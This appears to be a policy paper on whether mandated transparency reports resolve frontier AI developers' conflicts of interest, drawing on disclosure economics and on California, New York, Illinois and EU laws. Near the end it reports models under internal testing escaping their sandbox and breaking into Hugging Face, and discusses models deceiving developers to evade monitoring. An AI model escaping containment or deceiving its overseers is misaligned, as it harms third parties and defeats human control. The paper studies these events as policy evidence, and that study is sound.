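# Does mandated disclosure resolve conflicts of interest? Frontier AI developers and their transparency reports

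## Conflicts of interest, intermediaries and transparency reports

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgement but gain if that judgement leans one way. Examples include a doctor who takes fees from the maker of a drug she prescribes and an auditor who sells consulting services to the company whose accounts he checks. The usual policy response is to make the conflicted party disclose information and let people make up their own minds. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, observed that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest in business, government, the media or universities either includes disclosure or consists entirely of it.

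Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a conflict of interest. They test their own models for dangerous capabilities and decide whether the results permit a release, and they earn money once the model is on sale. Laws in several jurisdictions, including California, now require them to publish a transparency report when they release a model. Whether this requirement can resolve the conflict depends in part on what a conflict of interest is and on what the reports disclose.

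### What counts as a conflict

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest in three parts. The primary interest is whatever the person's judgement ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is anything else the person stands to gain, usually money, though it may be promotion, fame or a favour to a friend. The conflict is the set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence decisions about the primary one. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts more.

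In an intermediated market, buyers rely on a better-informed adviser, broker, rater or auditor, whom the sellers may pay. Suppose a borrower who doesn't know the lenders' terms asks a mortgage broker who does to find her a $300,000 loan over thirty years. One lender charges 6 per cent and pays the broker a commission of $3,000. Another charges 6.5 per cent and pays him $6,000. The more expensive loan would earn him an extra $3,000 and cost her about $98 more a month, or about $35,000 over its life.

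The broker has a conflict of interest before he recommends anything, and his recommendation can't remove it. If he picks the 6 per cent loan, his judgement was sound, but he still had the conflict. If he persuades himself, for client after client, that the more expensive lender's quicker approval is worth the money, he is biased, meaning that his judgement persistently leans in one direction. If he misreads a rate sheet, he has made an error, which could as easily have favoured the cheaper lender. He commits fraud if he tells the borrower that the cheaper lender turned her down when he never applied.

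Robertson, a law professor who studied how lay people respond to disclosures, found evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest may hurt them when the conflicted advice was not biased. This would be expected if disclosure leads them to discount advice they should have followed.

The National Academies reject two replies that a broker is likely to make when told he has a conflict of interest: that money would never influence him, and that people should judge his recommendations instead. Outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The people who depend on professional decisions often cannot tell good ones from bad, and the experts who can may get to review them only after the damage is done. Many of these decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept a decision may depend on whether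 they trust the person who made it.

Honesty is a weaker safeguard against conflicts of interest than it seems. Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, examines the strict rules that bind trustees, company directors and others who manage someone else's affairs, and argues that their real purpose is to guard against unreliable judgement, not theft. He uses psychologists' distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. Self-interest tends to work through automatic thinking and professional duty through deliberate thinking, so a conscientious person may be swayed without noticing and cannot tell how much to correct for it. She can therefore disclose the source of the bias, but not how much it affected her judgement.

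### Why buyers cannot check afterwards

The borrower will probably never learn how well the broker served her. She sees the loan she took but not the offers he left out, and she cannot know whether the cheaper lender would have accepted her. Economists call this kind of service a credence good because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

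In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast credence goods with goods that buyers can learn enough about. Everyone knows what petrol is and where to get it. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying, and they can find out what is in a bottle of wine by opening it. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that a car repair customer can keep worrying after paying, because she may have paid for work that was not done or that the car did not need.

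An AI model is partly like the wine, in that a programmer who uses one for a week learns whether it writes code that runs. But she learns very little about whether it would help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't tell her much either, because a catastrophe that is improbable in any one year usually won't happen, whether the developer assessed the risk carefully or not. The developer's claim that the risk is low is therefore close to a pure credence good, even where the model's everyday usefulness is not.

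### Disclosing an interest and disclosing facts

The word "disclosure" covers two acts. Disclosure of an interest means telling recipients what the speaker stands to gain, such as a commission, a fee or equity. Disclosure of facts means telling them about the product, such as its test results or risks. Recipients here are all those the disclosure is meant to inform, including users, business customers, investors, journalists, regulators and the public.

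If the broker tells the borrower that one lender pays him $6,000 and the other $3,000, she learns to be wary of his recommendation but still doesn't know which loan is better. If he instead gives her a complete list of the lenders' rates and fees, she can compare 6 per cent with 6.5 per cent herself and hardly needs to know about the commission.

An AI developer could disclose the facts by publishing every risk result it has, yet say nothing about what it gains from release. Everyone knows that the company sells models, but outsiders may not know how much depended on this particular release, such as a funding round or a large customer's contract tied to the date. How much that omission matters depends on how much judgement went into the results. If other researchers can rerun a test and get the same score, the company's finances don't affect the result. But whether the testers tried hard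 enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, is a matter of judgement, and readers have good reason to ask what the developer stood to gain. Publishing all the facts therefore leaves the conflict of interest in place but narrows the area in which it can do harm.

Now suppose that another developer publishes its staff's shareholdings and its revenue targets but no risk results. It has disclosed its interests in unusual detail, but a reader worried about safety can do almost nothing with them. Readers use a disclosed interest to discount a claim, that is, to correct it for the known bias of whoever makes it, and this developer has made no claim to correct. For an investor, however, the product is a share in the company, and a revenue target is a fact about that product. Whether a figure counts as an interest or as a fact about the product therefore depends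 on what the reader is trying to judge. For a reader judging a model's safety, equity and revenue are interests.

A transparency report consists mainly of facts. *California § 22757.12* (California Legislature, 2025) requires it to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its frontier AI framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers may include all of this in a system card, the longer document they often publish alongside a model.

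Nothing on that list concerns revenue, equity or what a delay would cost the company. The item on third-party evaluators comes closest, but a reader can learn from it that an outside body spent time on a model without learning the terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, also calls for disclosure of whether the developer pays the evaluator and whether it limits what the evaluator may reveal. Disclosing these terms would reveal the evaluator's interest, but not the developer's.

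A transparency report is like the broker's list of rates, except that a lender wrote it and it covers only that lender's own loan. Many of its entries are also the developer's own conclusions, which nobody can look up as they could a rate.

### Who is conflicted in frontier AI

AI developers, and the outside evaluators that depend on them, assess a model's risks while standing to gain from a favourable result. An evaluator may depend on the developer for money, access to the model, or both.

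| Who judges | What it gains from a favourable answer | Nearest older case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer, assessing its own model | It can release the model and sell it | A person with the power to choose a trustee who chooses himself |
| An evaluator that the developer pays | The fee, and perhaps the next contract | A credit-rating agency that bond issuers hire and can fire |
| An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test | Perhaps access to the next model | An auditor who could lose consulting work by giving a bad audit |

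The conflict of interest is most concentrated in the developer. In California, a large developer describes in its own framework how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, then assesses the model and reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that no company can credibly do this for its own product, however good its methods, just as companies do not audit their own financial statements. They also have a conflict of interest, because they work on outside evaluations and would gain if their view were widely accepted, but this does not make their argument wrong.

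One might object that a seller has no conflict of interest. A car dealer wants a high price and the customer wants a low one, but both know this, and nobody expects the dealer to be impartial. Valsan blames much of the confusion in the law on treating opposed interests as conflicts of interest. For him, a conflict requires a duty to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf. Such a duty arises when a person undertakes to act for another and has discretion over that other's interests.

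As a seller, a developer is in much the same position as the dealer. But it also publishes a framework in which it undertakes to assess catastrophic risk, and it has wide discretion over how to do so. Legislators rely on it to do this properly. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025), which created the reporting duty, state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Due care is less than the loyalty a trustee owes, and it seems doubtful that a court would hold a developer to a trustee's standard. But the developer still has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because people outside the company rely on it for an impartial assessment and the company benefits from a particular result.

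Valsan recounts an English case from 1889 in which people with the power to appoint "any other person" as trustee appointed themselves. The judge held the appointment invalid without needing to find that they were unfit or dishonest. He reasoned that nobody is free of bias about his own fitness for a post. A developer that declares its own model fit for release is open to the same doubt.

In the wide sense, a third-party evaluator is any outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer's risk assessment. Bommasani and colleagues use a stricter definition. They distinguish third parties, which have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, from the developer itself and its contractors, and they see independence as one of the main strengths of third-party assessment. By their standard, an outside laboratory under contract to the developer is not a third party, even if the transparency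 report lists it as one.

### How far the comparison with brokers goes

Developers resemble brokers in the ways that make disclosure attractive. Both know more than the people who depend on them. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. Developers and brokers also benefit from giving one answer rather than another, the question usually leaves room for judgement, and most recipients cannot check the answer afterwards.

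The developer's advantage in knowledge is also less complete than the broker's. A broker can read the rates off a sheet, whereas Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers, working alone, can fully understand their own technology and its harms. A developer that understates a risk may therefore be biased or may not know how large the risk is, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which.

Brokers and developers also have different roles. A broker stands between a borrower and several lenders and recommends other firms' products, so the borrower may be surprised to learn about the commission. A developer both sells and assesses its own model, and hardly anyone would learn anything new from a disclosure that it profits from the sales. A dependent evaluator is much closer to a broker, rater or auditor. Readers may take it for a neutral party, so disclosing its interest can tell them something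 they didn't know.

The largest difference is who bears the loss. A broker's bad advice mostly harms the client who asked for it, and a borrower who distrusts her broker can find another one or go straight to a bank. The harms that AI laws are meant to address can fall on anyone. The victim of an attack planned with a model's help, for example, may never have used the model or dealt with the company that released it. Some people don't know that they are customers, since a model may run inside another company's product. Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of society-wide effects once these systems are in wide use.

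## The argument that disclosure cures a conflict of interest

A mortgage broker who tells a borrower what each lender pays him still earns more from the more expensive loan. Disclosure can therefore cure the conflict of interest only through what the borrower does with the information and how the broker then responds. The argument that this will work depends on six premises.

### The six premises

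1. The disclosure is true and covers what matters. If the broker mentions one commission and leaves out the other, the borrower corrects for the wrong thing, and whatever she does next rests on a false picture.
2. Recipients notice and understand it. If she signs the page with the commissions on it unread, she behaves as she would have without it.
3. They discount by about the right amount. If she discounts too little, the broker can still steer her. If she discounts too much, she turns down sound advice.
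4. They have a better option and can take it. If lenders pay every broker in town in the same way, she may know that the advice is suspect and follow it anyway.
5. Their acting costs the discloser something. If a wary borrower leaves and an unwary one takes her place, the broker has lost nothing.
6. The discloser responds by reducing the conflict. A broker who is losing clients might switch to a flat fee. But he might also keep the commission and push his recommendations harder, and then the conflict remains.

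A defender of disclosure doesn't always need all six. If recipients receive a true disclosure, understand it and discount correctly, nobody is fooled. If they also have a better alternative, they can protect themselves, although the broker is as conflicted as before. The conflict itself shrinks only if losing them hurts him and he responds by changing how he earns his money. Sah (2023) concludes in *The paradox of disclosure* that the effect of disclosure depends critically on how it changes advisers' behaviour, as well as on how recipients process it.

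Self-protection may be enough for a borrower, but a person harmed by a frontier AI model may never have used it. Customers who switch to a safer model help that person only if their leaving makes the first developer more careful. Otherwise, the person relies on a regulator who reads the report and has the power to act on it. The argument for transparency reports therefore depends heavily on the last two premises.

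It is also less clear how a developer could reduce the conflict. A broker can charge a flat fee, but a developer can't stop profiting from its own models. It could let an outside body make some judgements, such as whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

Economic theory mainly addresses whether disclosures are complete and how much a recipient can learn by discounting them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical studies of direct communication into those where the expert can say anything and those where he can withhold information but cannot lie. A transparency report contains statements that fit each group, since outsiders can check some test results but not a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

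### What a listener can learn from a biased expert

The standard model of unverifiable advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert knows something that a listener doesn't and sends her a message, and she then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message doesn't directly affect his payoff and she can't check it. She is perfectly rational and knows exactly how he is biased, so the model assumes that disclosure of his interest has worked as well as it could.

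Suppose a client asks a financial adviser what fraction of her savings to put into stocks. The right fraction, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. If she chooses *a*, her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so being off by 0.2 is four times as bad as being off by 0.1. The adviser earns a little more on stocks, so he wants her to choose 0.05 more than the right fraction. His loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias of 0.05.

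The client might subtract 0.05 from the adviser's figure to correct for his bias. But if he expected that, he would add 0.10, and if she expected him to add 0.10, she would subtract 0.10. Whatever she subtracts, he gains by adding 0.05 more than that. She therefore can't believe any precise figure he gives, even though she knows exactly how large his bias is.

She can believe something vaguer. Suppose he tells her only that the right fraction is low (below about 0.133), middling (between 0.133 and 0.467) or high (above 0.467). She then chooses the midpoint of that range, about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An adviser who knows that the right fraction is exactly 0.133 would like her to choose 0.183. If he says "low" she will choose 0.067, and if he says "middling" she will choose 0.3. Both are about 0.117 away from what he wants, so he is indifferent between them. If the right fraction is any lower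 he prefers to say "low", and if it is a little higher he prefers to say "middling", so he has no reason to misreport. The same holds at 0.467. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them could do better by behaving differently, given what the other does.

At each cut-off, the adviser's target of *t* + *b* must lie halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side, so each range must be 4*b*, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. The three ranges have widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. With four ranges, the second, third and fourth would have to be wider than the first by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These differences add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so she can believe at most three distinct messages.

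Her expected loss with three messages is about 0.016. It would be 0.083 if she had no advice and chose 0.5, and 0 if the adviser were unbiased. The advice therefore helps her a lot, but her typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is still about 0.13, even though the adviser only wanted to move her by 0.05.

Knowing about a bias prevents deception, but it doesn't recover the information that the bias destroys. He has not deceived her, since her choice after each message is right on average, but she lacks detail. If the right fraction is 0.9, he can't convince her that it isn't 0.5. He loses too, because his expected loss is about 0.018, and it would be only 0.0025 if he could bind himself to tell her the exact truth.

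The loss grows quickly with the bias:

| Adviser's bias | Most messages the client can believe | Her expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 she learns nothing. These figures assume that they reach the most informative equilibrium, which isn't guaranteed, because there is always one in which the expert talks at random and she ignores him. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both would choose the most informative equilibrium before the expert learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's proof that equilibria of this form exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

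Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, write that the model can be used to explain why credit ratings are so coarse. A developer that calls a risk "low" without giving a number also sends a coarse message, though it may do so only because it doesn't know the number.

A client who has never heard of the adviser's bias and believes every word does better here than the informed client. He tells her the right fraction plus 0.05, she follows his advice, and she loses at most 0.0025, about a sixth of the informed client's loss. In this case, mistrust does more harm than the bias. The informed client does better if the adviser wants as much in stocks as possible regardless of the right fraction. He would tell the credulous client to put everything in stocks, for an expected loss of 0.333, whereas a client who knew his interest would ignore him and lose 0.083.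 Learning an expert's interest is most valuable when what he wants has little to do with the truth. AI developers are probably somewhere in between, since they gain from a release but would also suffer if people traced a disaster to their model.

Theorists have looked for ways to recover some of the lost detail, and one is to make communication less reliable. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a small chance of garbling the message can help at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations, so a listener who sees no pigeon can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt lets the two communicate where a reliable messenger would have been useless. Impartial mediators and several rounds of conversation can help too. But for the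 adviser and his client, the best possible arrangement of these kinds would cut her expected loss only from 0.0159 to about 0.0158. She would do better to commit in advance to letting an arbitrator decide for her based on what the adviser says.

The basic model also has only one listener, while a developer publishes for customers, investors and regulators at once. Blume and colleagues describe an extension by Farrell and Gibbons in which an expert addresses two listeners. Sometimes both can believe him when he speaks in public, although neither could have believed him in private. A developer may be in this position if it is tempted to exaggerate its model's abilities to investors and play them down to regulators, because it can't do both in the same document. But an expert who would have been honest with one listener alone may stop being credible once a second is listening.

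Another limit, which matters for the sixth premise, is that the model takes the bias as given, so it can't show whether disclosure would reduce the bias. Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions addresses this by letting sellers choose what they pay the adviser.

### Why sellers might disclose everything anyway

In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom studied sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. Under the right conditions, buyers read silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

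Suppose five developers have run the same test of how often their model's safeguards withstand an attack, with results of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent. Anyone can check a published result. Business customers know the five results but not which developer got which, and they will pay $1 for every percentage point they expect.

If all five stay silent, customers expect the average and pay each of them $50. The developers with 90 and 70 per cent can earn more by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that a silent developer has 50, 30 or 10 per cent, and they will pay it only $30, so the developer with 50 per cent publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 20, so the developer with 30 per cent also publishes. Only the developer with 10 per cent is left, and customers can infer its result.

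No law required any of this, and no customer had to work out how biased the developers were. But it depends on four conditions. Customers must be able to verify the claims, publishing must be cheap, customers must be sceptical of silence, and they must know what each developer could have disclosed. Changing the example to break one condition at a time gives quite different results:

| Change to the example | Who stays silent | What customers pay a silent developer |
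| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The developer with 10% | $10 |
| Publishing costs $15 | Those with 30% and 10% | $20 |
| Half the customers take silence to mean an average result | Those with 30% and 10% | $35 on average |
| Five more developers never ran the test, and customers can't tell which | Those with 30% and 10%, and the five without results | About $41 |
| Customers have never heard of such attacks and assume the safeguards always hold | All five | $100 |

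If customers can't verify claims, the table doesn't apply. Every developer would say 90 per cent, so customers would learn nothing and would pay each one $50.

Even a small cost of publishing can matter, and for a developer that cost includes whatever the details give away to competitors or attackers. Having more sources of information may not make up for this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, which analyzes how several senders affect one another, finds that when disclosure is costly, one sender's disclosure can discourage another's, and the recipient can end up worse off with additional senders.

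Scepticism can also fail when favourable information is available from another source. *When Public Signals Backfire* considers recipients who are partly naive and who see public information related to what the sender knows. The more favourable this information is, the better silence looks and the less the sender discloses. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction. In some cases the public information reduced disclosure so much that recipients knew less than they would have without it. A developer with a good reputation for safety may therefore lose less by staying silent than an unknown developer would.

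In the last two rows of the table, customers don't know what the developer could have disclosed, but for different reasons. In the fourth, they don't know whether it has a result. Morgan and Stocken (2017) prove that this uncertainty rules out complete truth-telling in their model, because senders with something to hide can pass for senders with nothing to report. In the fifth, customers don't know that the risk exists. Even the developer whose safeguards work 90 per cent of the time would lose money by publishing, because its customers would be learning for the first time that the safeguards ever fail. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find the same tendency in a model of a monopoly, where the firm is less likely to disclose a possible adverse effect when a larger share of consumers is unaware of it.

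If all four conditions held, a legal duty to disclose facts would add very little. The best argument for the duty is that they often don't hold, though the duty fixes some failures better than others. The developer with 30 per cent must publish even when it would benefit from silence, and readers can learn what to look for from a statutory list of items. However, a developer that never ran a test has no result to publish, unless the law also requires the test. A duty to publish also doesn't enable outsiders to check a judgement about acceptable risk.

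### When revealing an interest makes advice worse

Requiring an expert to disclose his bias can hurt his listener, even if she would otherwise be wary of him. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, consider an expert whose bias the listener doesn't know and whose claims she can't check. They show that in many cases both do better when he doesn't have to reveal the bias.

The financial adviser example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all advisers earn more on stocks and want the client to choose 0.05 more than the right fraction, while the other half earn more on bonds and want her to choose 0.05 less. She doesn't know which kind she has. If he tells her to put 0.60 into stocks, the right fraction is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65, so her best choice is 0.60. That is what he wanted, so he has no reason to distort his advice. Except near the ends of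 the scale, she is always off by 0.05, and her expected loss is about 0.0023. If he has to tell her which kind he is, he can again send only three vague messages, and her expected loss is 0.016, nearly seven times as much.

The example makes secrecy look better than it otherwise might, because the two biases cancel out. When an AI developer assesses its own model, outsiders know which way it is biased, though perhaps not how strongly. Li and Madarász's findings favour secrecy less clearly in such cases. Hiding the bias allows the more biased expert to communicate more precisely, but they find that it may do the same for the less biased one when the two lean in different directions. The objection is stronger for an outside evaluator, because it may be unclear which way the evaluator leans. It might favour a developer that pays it, or exaggerate risks to win attention or further work.

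A related objection concerns experts whose evidence can be checked. In their preliminary paper *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) assume that the expert can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. They think this is reasonable where lies are detectable and the penalties severe. They also assume that the expert may have no evidence, so the listener can't tell whether a silent expert is hiding something or doesn't know.

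In the same example, suppose the client knows the size of the adviser's bias but not its direction. If he shows her nothing, she chooses 0.5. An adviser who favours stocks will therefore hide evidence that the right fraction is somewhat below 0.5, and one who favours bonds will hide evidence that it is somewhat above. If he must reveal that he favours stocks, his silence looks more suspicious, and she chooses something below 0.5. But if he was silent because he knew nothing, 0.5 would have been her best choice. When the bias is small, disclosure has no benefit to offset this error, because he still hides evidence over a range just as wide as before.

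When his bias is larger, her suspicion pushes her choice so far down that he has fewer results worth hiding, so he shows her more. If he has evidence half the time, their formula implies that disclosure hurts her when his bias is below about 0.23 and helps her when it is above that. If he has evidence nine times in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.17. If he always has evidence, disclosure helps her.

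Disclosure generally does only modest harm in this model. When the adviser has evidence half the time and his bias is 0.05, her expected loss is about 0.042, and disclosure raises it by about 0.00001. Disclosure does the most harm at a bias of about 0.21, where it raises her loss by only about 7 per cent, compared with the nearly sevenfold increase when she can't check anything he says. The theoretical objections to disclosing interests are therefore much stronger for a developer's unverifiable judgements than for its test results.

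Li and Liu find that disclosure can hurt even when every expert leans the same way, as developers do, provided that the biases are small and vary in size. But most of their calculations assume that every state of the world is equally likely, and in one example they discuss with a different distribution, hiding the bias is no longer better. They also find that the expert always expects to do better with his bias hidden, so he won't volunteer it. Where listeners would gain from knowing it, they will probably need a law that makes him disclose it.

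## What frontier developers must disclose and what their reports leave out

A legal duty to disclose is most useful when a developer has a result it would rather not publish. Whether that result becomes public depends on which documents the law requires, who may read them and what the developer may leave out. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed disclosure laws. Testing the first premise, that the disclosure is true and covers what matters, begins with the texts of these laws.

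### What each law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on large developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish its frontier AI framework, and to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a report, but the report doesn't have to cover catastrophic risk, however dangerous the model is.

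The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this almost word for word. New York's law differed more until an amendment replaced its threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which largely matches the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

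| Law | What the public gets | What goes to the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer's framework, and a transparency report when it deploys a model | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a statement naming large owners |
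| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format; from 2028, a redacted audit report | Regular summaries on internal use; incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the data used to train the model | Model reports, which cover how the developer uses the model, among other things |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), reports there go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the attorney general. The machine-readable format is unique to Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It should make reports easier to compare, but it doesn't add any information to them.

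The EU divides information between the public and regulators differently. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for this in July 2025 (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also write a report on each model. The report must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to build and check other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) classes these reports with the private ones that regulators receive under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Their main reader is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

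A developer can be franker in a confidential report to a regulator than in a public one, because the confidential report reveals little to competitors and attackers. But customers, researchers and people whom the model might harm then depend on officials to notice problems, and they can't tell whether those officials are careful.

### Who gains from the release

New York and Illinois, like California, don't require a transparency report to disclose what the developer stands to gain or what it pays its evaluators. New York requires the same items as California, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists very similar ones for Illinois. In the EU, the public document covers training data, so it doesn't reveal these interests either.

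The California and New York laws also don't require a developer to name the people who decided to release a model. A reader may learn from the developer's framework that a committee decides, but not who was on the committee when it considered a particular model, whether anyone objected, or how much the members' shares were likely to gain.

New York comes closest to requiring disclosure of an interest. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there until it has filed a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the developer or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear from the act whether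 it must also publish the owners' names.

Even if it does, the list will mostly omit the people who judge the risks. Suppose a private developer is worth $500 billion and its head of safety owns 0.01 per cent of it, or $50 million. If approving a release adds 2 per cent to the company's value, she gains $1 million. The list will omit her but include an investor who owns 6 per cent and has never seen a test result.

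### What a developer can leave out

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer decides what to redact, and the provision on redactions doesn't require anyone else to approve its decisions before publication.

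Readers can tell when a developer has redacted something, but not when a summary has left something out. Suppose a developer runs twelve tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two give worrying results. If it reports each test and blacks out those two, it must explain the redactions. It can avoid this by writing only that the model gave limited help across the twelve tests.

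The developer also decides much of what there is to summarize, because it assesses the model against its own thresholds. It also chooses how to determine when a model has changed enough to require a new public report, though it must describe its method. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the bill became law, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company that promises little and does little can still file an accurate report.

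A developer must not publish materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. To answer the bill's opponents, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

If a developer knows that its model gives useful help with a weapon in 12 of 100 attempts but publishes a figure of 2, it has made a false statement in bad faith, and the exception won't protect it. If it publishes 12 and calls the risk low, the figure is true and the conclusion is a judgement that it may sincerely hold. The developer might also publish 2 because its testers tried for one afternoon and got that result, when a determined attacker would have got 12. Its report would then describe the test accurately but understate how often the model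 can help with a weapon.

An exception for good faith excuses the kind of error that a conflict of interest tends to produce. If self-interest sways people without their noticing, as Valsan argues, then sincerity is poor evidence of sound judgement. Regulators must therefore rely mostly on the requirement that the statement be reasonable. They may struggle to show that it wasn't, since experts disagree about how hard testers should try and how much risk is acceptable. Without the exception, though, a developer might publish as little as possible, for fear that an honest early estimate would later turn out to be wrong. With it, the ban will probably deter invented results much more than it corrects slanted conclusions.

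The ban is also limited to statements. The sentence about twelve tests might count as misleading, because a reader would take it to mean that all twelve went well. It is harder to see how the ban could apply to a developer that left out a risk that neither the law nor its own framework required it to mention.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore use its most capable model internally for months, even to build the next one, without publishing a report on it.

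Developers confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to make their risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement. From 2027, the office will report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but it will anonymize and aggregate the information, so a customer comparing two developers won't learn which of them had the incidents.

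In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in anyway. Within days, Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, which didn't trigger California's law either.

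SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident goes a long way towards explaining this:

| Kind of incident | When it counts | The Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | If it results in death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
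| A catastrophic risk materializes | If harm results, where a catastrophic risk means one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this scale, as far as anyone has reported |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | If this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

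Only the row on deception might have applied. Two models escaping a sandbox and hacking another company could well be evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. But it would have to be established that the models deceived OpenAI and didn't merely exploit a flaw in its security, and OpenAI is the first to make that judgement. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Near misses can therefore go unreported, even though they are often the best available evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet.

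New York uses the same four categories, so developers would presumably not have to report the same break-in there either. But the RAISE Act authorizes the state office to consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to close some of the gap without a new statute.

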